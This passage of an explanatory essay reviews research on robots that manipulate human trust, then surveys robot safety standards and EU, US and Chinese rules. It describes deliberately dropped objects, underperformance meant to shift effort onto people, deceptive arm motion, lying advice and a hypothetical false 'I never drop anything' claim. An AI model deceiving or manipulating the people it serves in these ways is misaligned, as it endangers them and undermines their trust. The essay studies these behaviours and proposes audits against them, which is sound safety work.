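Planning with trust can also help people. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a POMDP for a robot arm that clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm moves towards an object, the person can let it continue or step in and take the object herself. The team's rewards are:

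| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people online to model how trust changes and how it affects a person's decision to step in. They then compared the resulting plan with one that ignored trust, in an online experiment with 201 people and a laboratory experiment with 20 people and a real robot arm.

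The robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first because it was worth the most, while the trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the robot was trust-aware. With the real arm, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

The robot never failed in these experiments, so people were right to let it continue. However, moving three plastic bottles successfully is weak evidence that a robot can carry a wine glass, and the same order could lead people to overtrust a robot that often breaks glasses. Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two plans, so the benefit may have come mainly from leaving the risky objects until people had seen a few successes.

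Chen and colleagues also calculated what the robot should do if it would drop the glass 90% of the time. It should begin with the can to test the person's trust. If she doesn't step in, it should drop the bottles on purpose, so that she will probably take the glass herself.

If the robot takes the glass, its expected reward is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9, or −7.8, compared with 0 if the person steps in. For this calculation, the team reduced the reward for each bottle to 0.3, so dropping all three loses the robot at most 0.9. This is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass herself. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 points.

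In 10,000 simulated runs, the team scored −1.36 on average with this plan, better than the −1.65 it scored with a plan that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate dropping with human participants.

The deliberate drops make her trust in the robot more accurate for the glass, but they deceive her about how well it handles the bottles. A robot that could talk, unlike the arm in the study, could just tell her that it usually drops wine glasses.

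### One plate instead of two

Chen's robot has the same goal as the person. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) examines what happens when the robot's goal differs from the person's and the person doesn't know it.

In their example, a robot and a person set a table in two turns. Only one of them can carry plates in a given turn, and can carry at most two. Each scores one point for every plate on the table, whoever carried it, but loses points for the effort of carrying, so each would rather the other did it. Carrying *u* plates in a turn takes 0.2*u*² points from the robot's score or 0.25*u*² from the person's.

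| | Plates carried by robot | Plates carried by person | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's goal | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person trusts the robot's actions | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

In the second row, the robot brings one plate when it could bring two. The person concludes that carrying is hard for it and does the rest. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2 points, and the table is one plate short. The robot has said nothing false, and its reward contains no term for deception.

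The trick works even on a person who knows that the robot may be trying to influence her, if she starts out very unsure how hard carrying is for it. It fails if she suspects the robot and also has good reason to think that carrying is easy for it.

Losey and Sadigh then tested a related strategy on ten people aged 18 to 29, who used a keyboard to balance an on-screen pendulum. In one condition, a virtual robot helped throughout. In the other, it first pushed the pendulum off balance so that the person would take over. People did significantly more of the work in the second condition, and the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time.

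The survey suggests that people didn't notice how little they understood. They rated their understanding of the robot's objective similarly in both conditions (5.45 and 5.05 out of 7). But their agreement that the robot aimed for an upright pendulum fell from 5.60 to 3.45, although this was one of its goals in both conditions.

This experiment shows that a robot's actions can mislead people about its goal, but the robot didn't learn to do this, because the researchers wrote the misleading strategy themselves, drawing on their model. They meant it to be useful, since patients in rehabilitation can come to depend on a robot that helps too much. A patient might well agree to less help if a therapist explained it first, and then the robot wouldn't need to mislead her.

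### Misleading with the arm

A robot can also mislead people by the way it moves. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing the robot is not heading for its actual goal. Deceptive motion is the opposite of legible motion, so in a handover it could lead someone to reach into the arm's path.

Their method assumes that an observer expects efficient movement. The probability she assigns to a goal *G* is proportional to

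exp(*V*₀ − *C* − *V*₁)

Here *V*₀ is the lowest possible cost of moving from the start to *G*, *C* is the cost of the movement so far, and *V*₁ is the lowest possible cost of reaching *G* from the current position. Suppose two bottles each cost 1 unit to reach directly. The arm's movement so far has cost 0.6 units, and finishing would cost another 0.5 for the left bottle or 1.1 for the right one. The observer then puts the probability that the left bottle is the target at about 65%. A robot reaching for the right bottle deceives her by choosing the path that keeps that bottle's probability as low as possible for as long as possible.

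Twelve people played a game against a real robot arm that used this method. They had to guess which of two bottles the arm was reaching for and take it first. After two honest practice rounds, the arm deceived them, and their trust in it fell significantly. Seven people thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three thought the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons. Those three might assume the same of a care robot whose arm misled them.

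Deception can also last longer if the robot is sometimes honest. In an online experiment, 51 people each watched a dot move towards one of two goals six times. A dot that always feinted towards the wrong goal fooled everyone at first but far fewer people by the end. A dot that feinted the first time and then randomly mixed feints with honest movements fooled people more often overall, because the honest movements gave them a reason to keep believing it.

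### How close is this to a real handover?

None of these studies shows a robot learning to manipulate people in a physical task. The lying strategies in Guo and Yu's study worked only on simulated people, and the researchers designed the deception that real people encountered. None of the studies tested whether a robot driven by a language model would learn such strategies from working with people.

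Chen's table-clearing robot comes closest to manipulating trust. Its planning software calculated that it should build trust by moving bottles before it reached for the glass, and this changed how people behaved beside a real arm. But the robot could carry the glass safely, so people were not misled about its ability to do so.

More recent work is moving towards robots that manage trust during a task. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes an experiment in which people worked with a delivery robot. The researchers used the participants' behaviour to model how trust changes after failures and different responses to them. A long explanation was best for restoring low trust, while denial was best for preventing a loss of trust after a failure. The researchers plan to use the model to compute an optimal policy for managing trust and then test it on people.

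The finding about denial suggests that if such a policy is rewarded for high trust, it might learn that the best response to a failure is to deny it.

### Rewarding accurate trust

Suppose a café robot successfully hands over three cups in four, so a customer should put its reliability at 0.75. It drops her cup. If it admits the failure, her estimate becomes 0.70, and if it denies it, her estimate stays at 0.90. A reward equal to her trust favours the denial. A reward for calibrated trust could instead be

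−(*t* − *p*)²

where *t* is her estimate and *p* is the robot's actual reliability. The denial then scores −0.0225 and the admission −0.0025, so the robot does better by admitting the failure.

Rezaei Khavas and colleagues also argue that designers should calibrate trust rather than maximise it. The two aims need not conflict. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) describes planning software that calibrates what a person and a robot believe about each other's intentions and abilities. In the paper's experiments, the software improved both team performance and people's trust.

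Calibration is an incomplete goal. If a customer estimates the robot's reliability at 0.50, the robot could earn a perfect calibration score by dropping cups until its reliability falls to 0.50. The reward therefore has to penalise failures separately, by enough to outweigh that gain. Chen's deliberate drops also show that a robot can correct someone's trust by deceiving them. The robot also needs a measure of how much the person trusts it, and Jelínek and Fischer call the lack of a continuous one a major obstacle to regulating trust.

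### Rewarding honest reports

A designer can reward the robot for accurate statements about itself, which avoids the need to measure trust. Before each handover, the robot could announce a probability *q* that it will succeed. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, then penalizes it by (1 − *q*)² if it succeeds and *q*² if it fails. For a robot that succeeds 75% of the time, announcing 95% produces an average penalty of 0.228, while announcing 75% produces 0.188, the lowest possible.

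This penalty depends on the forecast and the outcome, not on whether the customer believes the forecast. If she can't affect whether the handover succeeds, the robot gains nothing from a false forecast. But in a real handover she can affect the outcome, for example by using two hands, and the robot has other rewards. In Guo's example, a penalty for false advice would have to exceed the 19.6 points that lying saves.

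A robot can also give people evidence, which is better than advice alone. Guo's robot could send only two messages, "wear gear" or "don't". If it could show what its scanner had found, a distrustful partner could check the evidence and would have less reason to do the opposite of what the robot advised. Similarly, a handover robot could show a wary patient the temperature of the cup.

### Auditing what the robot does

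Incentives can fail in ways a designer doesn't foresee, so developers also need to check behaviour directly. A simple test, suggested by Guo's model, is to keep the threat the same, change only the partner's level of trust, and see whether the advice changes. A manipulative robot would switch from "wear gear" to "don't" as trust fell below about 0.5. For a handover robot, testers could act confident or wary while taking the same hot mug. The robot may reasonably move more slowly for the wary tester, but it should tell both testers the same temperature.

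The tests should include statements that people can't check, since Yu's trust-aware robot lied mostly when the cards stayed face down. If the robot tells a customer that she let go of the cup too early, she may have no way of knowing whether that's true, but an auditor could compare the claim with the force readings and the time the gripper opened. Auditors should also test the robot with people it won't meet again, because Guo's robot went back to lying at the last site.

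A robot's movements need a separate check for deception. Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot that can plan deceptive motion can also measure when it is deceiving someone by accident. Before an arm hands a patient a cup, its software could calculate where the movement will seem to be heading from her seat, and choose another path if she would probably guess wrong.

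## What do standards and laws require?

Whether a company has to audit a robot in these ways depends partly on where people will use it. Laws tend to set broad duties, such as selling only safe machines, and leave the engineering detail to standards.

A safety standard is a document in which experts agree on the hazards of a type of product, how to reduce them and how to check the result. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, said at a conference on humanoids that standards are not law, but that the market makes companies follow them because customers and regulators ask for certification (ZDNet Korea, *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026).

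Under EU law, if a manufacturer follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may use another method, but then has to show that the product meets them. Where no harmonised standard exists, the legal requirements still apply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers in that case to assess risks against current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology.

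### Arms in factories

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the application, meaning the robot, its gripper, the objects it handles and the space around it. ISO revised both in 2025. Part 1 grew from 50 to 95 pages and Part 2 from 72 to 223, according to Rocking Robots.

One aim of the revision was to state explicitly that the standard covers the parts a robot handles and its intended use. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the 2011 edition covered a robot with its gripper and left readers to infer the rest. If an arm hands scissors to a worker, whoever assesses the installation has to consider the scissors as well as the arm.

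The revised standard also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", according to IDEC, a supplier of automation equipment. The change makes sense because an arm that is safe for passing someone a sponge may not be safe for passing a knife.

ANSI, the American standards institute, lists several other changes. The standard now sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for functional safety, meaning how dependably functions such as a protective stop must work. It specifies how to test the maximum force of a Class I robot and adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety, since an intruder who raised an arm's speed limit could injure someone.

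The revision incorporated the guidance on collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066, but the contact limits are still not binding. Machine Design reports that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a separate standard.

### Service robots and robots that can fall over

A barista arm that serves the public falls under ISO 13482, not ISO 10218. ISO 13482 covers service robots in personal and commercial use and excludes industrial and medical ones. The current edition dates from 2014. In June 2026, ISO listed the final draft of a new edition as awaiting approval. The draft takes account of the conditions under which robots and people touch, and adds information on functional safety.

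Neither standard was written for walking factory robots. In a proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, the British standards body BSI says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance. An emergency stop that cuts the power can also make a robot that has to balance fall.

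Work on ISO 25785-1 began in May 2025. According to ZDNet Korea, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they hope to publish the standard around May 2028. In June 2026, ISO listed the text as a committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies comment. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

Little seems to have changed since June. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a trade magazine's guide, reported on 21 September that none of the five ISO texts it reviewed on humanoids and legged robots had been published. The new ISO 13482 was still awaiting final approval.

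Even when it is finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also will not cover robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under a person's control. The standard would therefore not cover the show in Xinjiang where a humanoid kicked a boy, whether or not a person was steering the robot.

| Robot | ISO safety standard | Status |
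|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm passing tools to factory workers | ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 |
| Arm serving coffee to customers | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, revision awaiting approval |
| Humanoid in a warehouse closed to the public | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |
| Humanoid in a home or shopping centre | ISO 13482, with no separate standard for balancing | 2014 edition, revision awaiting approval |

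The same humanoid can fall under different rows if, for example, it carries boxes on weekdays and greets visitors at a Saturday open day, and each use needs a different assessment. ISO's working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots, ISO 25874, could eventually reduce this problem. The draft notes that people of any age or ability may use a service robot, whereas the contact limits came from tests on healthy adults.

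### The EU's two laws

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It sets health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service in the EU. The regulation also addresses software, autonomous systems and AI, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks.

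The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have added a second set of duties for AI that affects a machine's safety, such as a vision system that detects people. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament tried to exempt a range of regulated products, arguing that a second set of rules would duplicate work and raise costs. The negotiations nearly failed over this dispute.

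In the end, legislators moved only machinery out of the AI Act's main regime for regulated products. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, and Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. It also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which leaves these dates:

- **20 January 2027:** The Machinery Regulation applies.
- **2 December 2027:** The AI Act's duties begin for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain uses of biometric identification.
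- **2 August 2028:** The duties begin for high-risk AI in other regulated products. By the same date, equivalent requirements for machinery have to apply under the Machinery Regulation.

The European Commission still has to write those equivalent requirements. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until then, a manufacturer can gain the presumption of conformity for high-risk AI by following harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

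Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the wait a "two-year limbo" and objects that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. The gap is narrower than that suggests because, as EUROGIP points out, the Machinery Regulation's essential safety requirements still apply in full.

Much will depend on which software counts as a "safety component". The amended AI Act includes AI whose failure would endanger someone's health, but excludes AI used solely for convenience or user assistance, with no bearing on safety. A planner that chooses which mug to bring probably ought to count, even though it may look like a convenience, because someone could get scalded if it mistakes a full mug for an empty one.

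Postponing the high-risk duties did not postpone the AI Act's bans, most of which have applied since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. To break this rule, a technique has to do three things:

1. It appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision.
2. It leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
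3. It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers AI that causes such harm by exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, which could matter for care robots.

### American workplaces

OSHA has regulated robots mainly through general rules. US law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Other OSHA rules cover machine guards and locking off the power during maintenance.

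R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that employers knew, or should have known, about a hazard. The people who write the standard therefore have some influence over what the law requires in practice. According to Rocking Robots, a safety consultant from Honda chairs the R15.06 drafting subcommittee, and a manager from the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman is vice chair.

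These rules protect only employees, so a customer scalded by a café's robot arm would have to rely on other law, such as product liability.

### China's codes for humanoids

China has started to register individual humanoids. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a standard that gives each robot a 29-digit code identifying its country, manufacturer, model and serial number. Manufacturers must recall products with common defects, and nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot. By late May, more than 28,000 robots had codes.

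周 (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, reports that the standard also requires anyone who replaces a key part to have authorisation, link the code to the robot again and retest it. This makes sense for handovers, because a grip force that was safe before could be too weak for a new gripper with smoother fingers.

The scheme's legal force is less clear. Xinhua describes the rule as "no code, no market access", but also says companies have "signed up". The Chinese report says large-scale implementation is the key to making the standard industry practice.

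A code also isn't enough to determine the cause of an accident. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee behind the standard, said that without reliable real-time data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defect. Investigators could use the code to identify the robot that kicked the boy in Xinjiang, but they would need other data to find out whether an operator had pressed a button.

More detailed rules may follow. Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* reports that China has presented its first national system of standards for humanoid robots, including a part on safety and ethics. In August 2026, the industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), these standards would include ethical requirements and assessments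 of social impact. Public comment closed on 23 September.

### A cup of tea at home

Suppose a company starts selling a home humanoid robot in the EU in February 2027. One of these robots brings its owner a mug of tea, but she hesitates because she has seen it drop one. The robot says, "Trust me, I never drop anything," although it drops one cup in four. She takes the mug with one hand, the gripper opens too early, and the tea scalds her wrist.

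The Machinery Regulation is the main rule that covers the burn. Its requirements include protecting people from hot materials and falling objects, so the company should have considered the risk of the robot letting go too early before selling it. Following ISO 13482 would help with this, but contact limits would not, because the robot never pressed on her. Product liability law determines whether she receives compensation.

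The Machinery Regulation leaves some household appliances to other EU safety laws, and a manufacturer might claim that a tea-making robot is one of them. But ISS, Serbia's standards institute, lists the draft of ISO 13482, which covers personal robots, under the Machinery Regulation. This suggests that standards bodies regard at least some home robots as machinery.

The manipulation ban could apply to the robot's persuasion if the harm is significant, because the robot's false claim led her to use one hand and left her less able to judge the risk. If one dropped mug in 50 causes a serious scald, a drop rate of one in four means one serious scald in every 200 handovers, or about one every ten weeks for someone who takes three mugs a day. A court could reasonably find that significant harm is likely at that rate.

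Small changes to the case weaken the argument. If the robot drops one cup in 1,000 and says only "trust me", it has encouraged her without deceiving her. If it drops one in four and looks hurt until she reaches out, it has said nothing false, so the case depends on whether its expression is a purposefully manipulative technique. If the robot learned the line by trial and error, the company could argue that nobody used it purposefully. The ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so this defence might fail, but the wording does not rule it out.

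Moving machinery out of the AI Act's main regime may also exempt some AI in robots from the Act's ban on manipulation. Under the amended Article 2, only a short list of articles applies to high-risk AI in machines. Article 5, which contains the ban, is not on that list, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also shows. A model that both talks and moves the robot's arm could count as high-risk, but only if the law also requires an outside body to assess the robot. On a literal reading, the ban would then not apply to that model, though it would still apply to a separate chatbot with no safety role. Legislators are unlikely to have meant to give the more dangerous system more freedom to manipulate people, and a court might well read the article differently.

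| Rule | Does it cover the burn? | Does it cover the persuasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, if the robot counts as machinery | Not directly |
| ISO 13482 | Yes, but it is voluntary | Its stated scope does not mention it |
| AI Act's manipulation ban | Only as harm caused by manipulation | Possibly, if the harm is significant |
| ISO 10218 and ISO 25785-1 | No, they cover industrial robots | No |
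| OSHA's rules | No, she is not an employee | No |
| China's registration scheme | Helps with recalls of robots in China | No |

The rules help the owner even less if the robot never spills the tea. She may trust it far more than she should for months, but the manipulation ban applies only if serious harm is reasonably likely. There are also no finished standards for the gaze, gestures and tone of voice that can shift her trust. A working group called HRI4Humanoids is developing some, but its *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* is a survey that collects basic information from experts.

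### Should the rules wait?

Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, wants US policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards to binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique, which reports her recommendations, notes that Agility has a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, there is a good argument for waiting. Experts have not agreed on what a humanoid is, according to Franklin, because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels. A rule based on today's robots could require the wrong thing. For example, a law that made every robot cut its motors when a person came close would work for an arm on a bench but could make a 60 kg humanoid fall on a child.

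Rules can also take effect before companies know how to comply. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late, and Caroli writes that many people considered the original timetable unworkable for industry. A small company might have to pay for an assessment in 2027, then redesign its robot when the standard appears a year later.

Safety engineers reply that waiting also causes problems. Franklin advises companies to plan for safety and certification from the start of development, partly because a shared standard would spare them from redesigning a robot for each country. Early planning is especially important for balancing robots, because a company can't easily add a safe way to fall once it has chosen the robot's weight and joints. A standard also helps buyers. Without one, a café owner comparing two robots must rely on each manufacturer's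 own definition of "safe".

The makers' argument is strongest against detailed design rules and much weaker against duties to record failures, report injuries and tell customers honestly how often a robot drops things. A company can do all of these whatever its robot's design. However, the EU's reporting duties for high-risk AI in machinery may not apply until August 2028.
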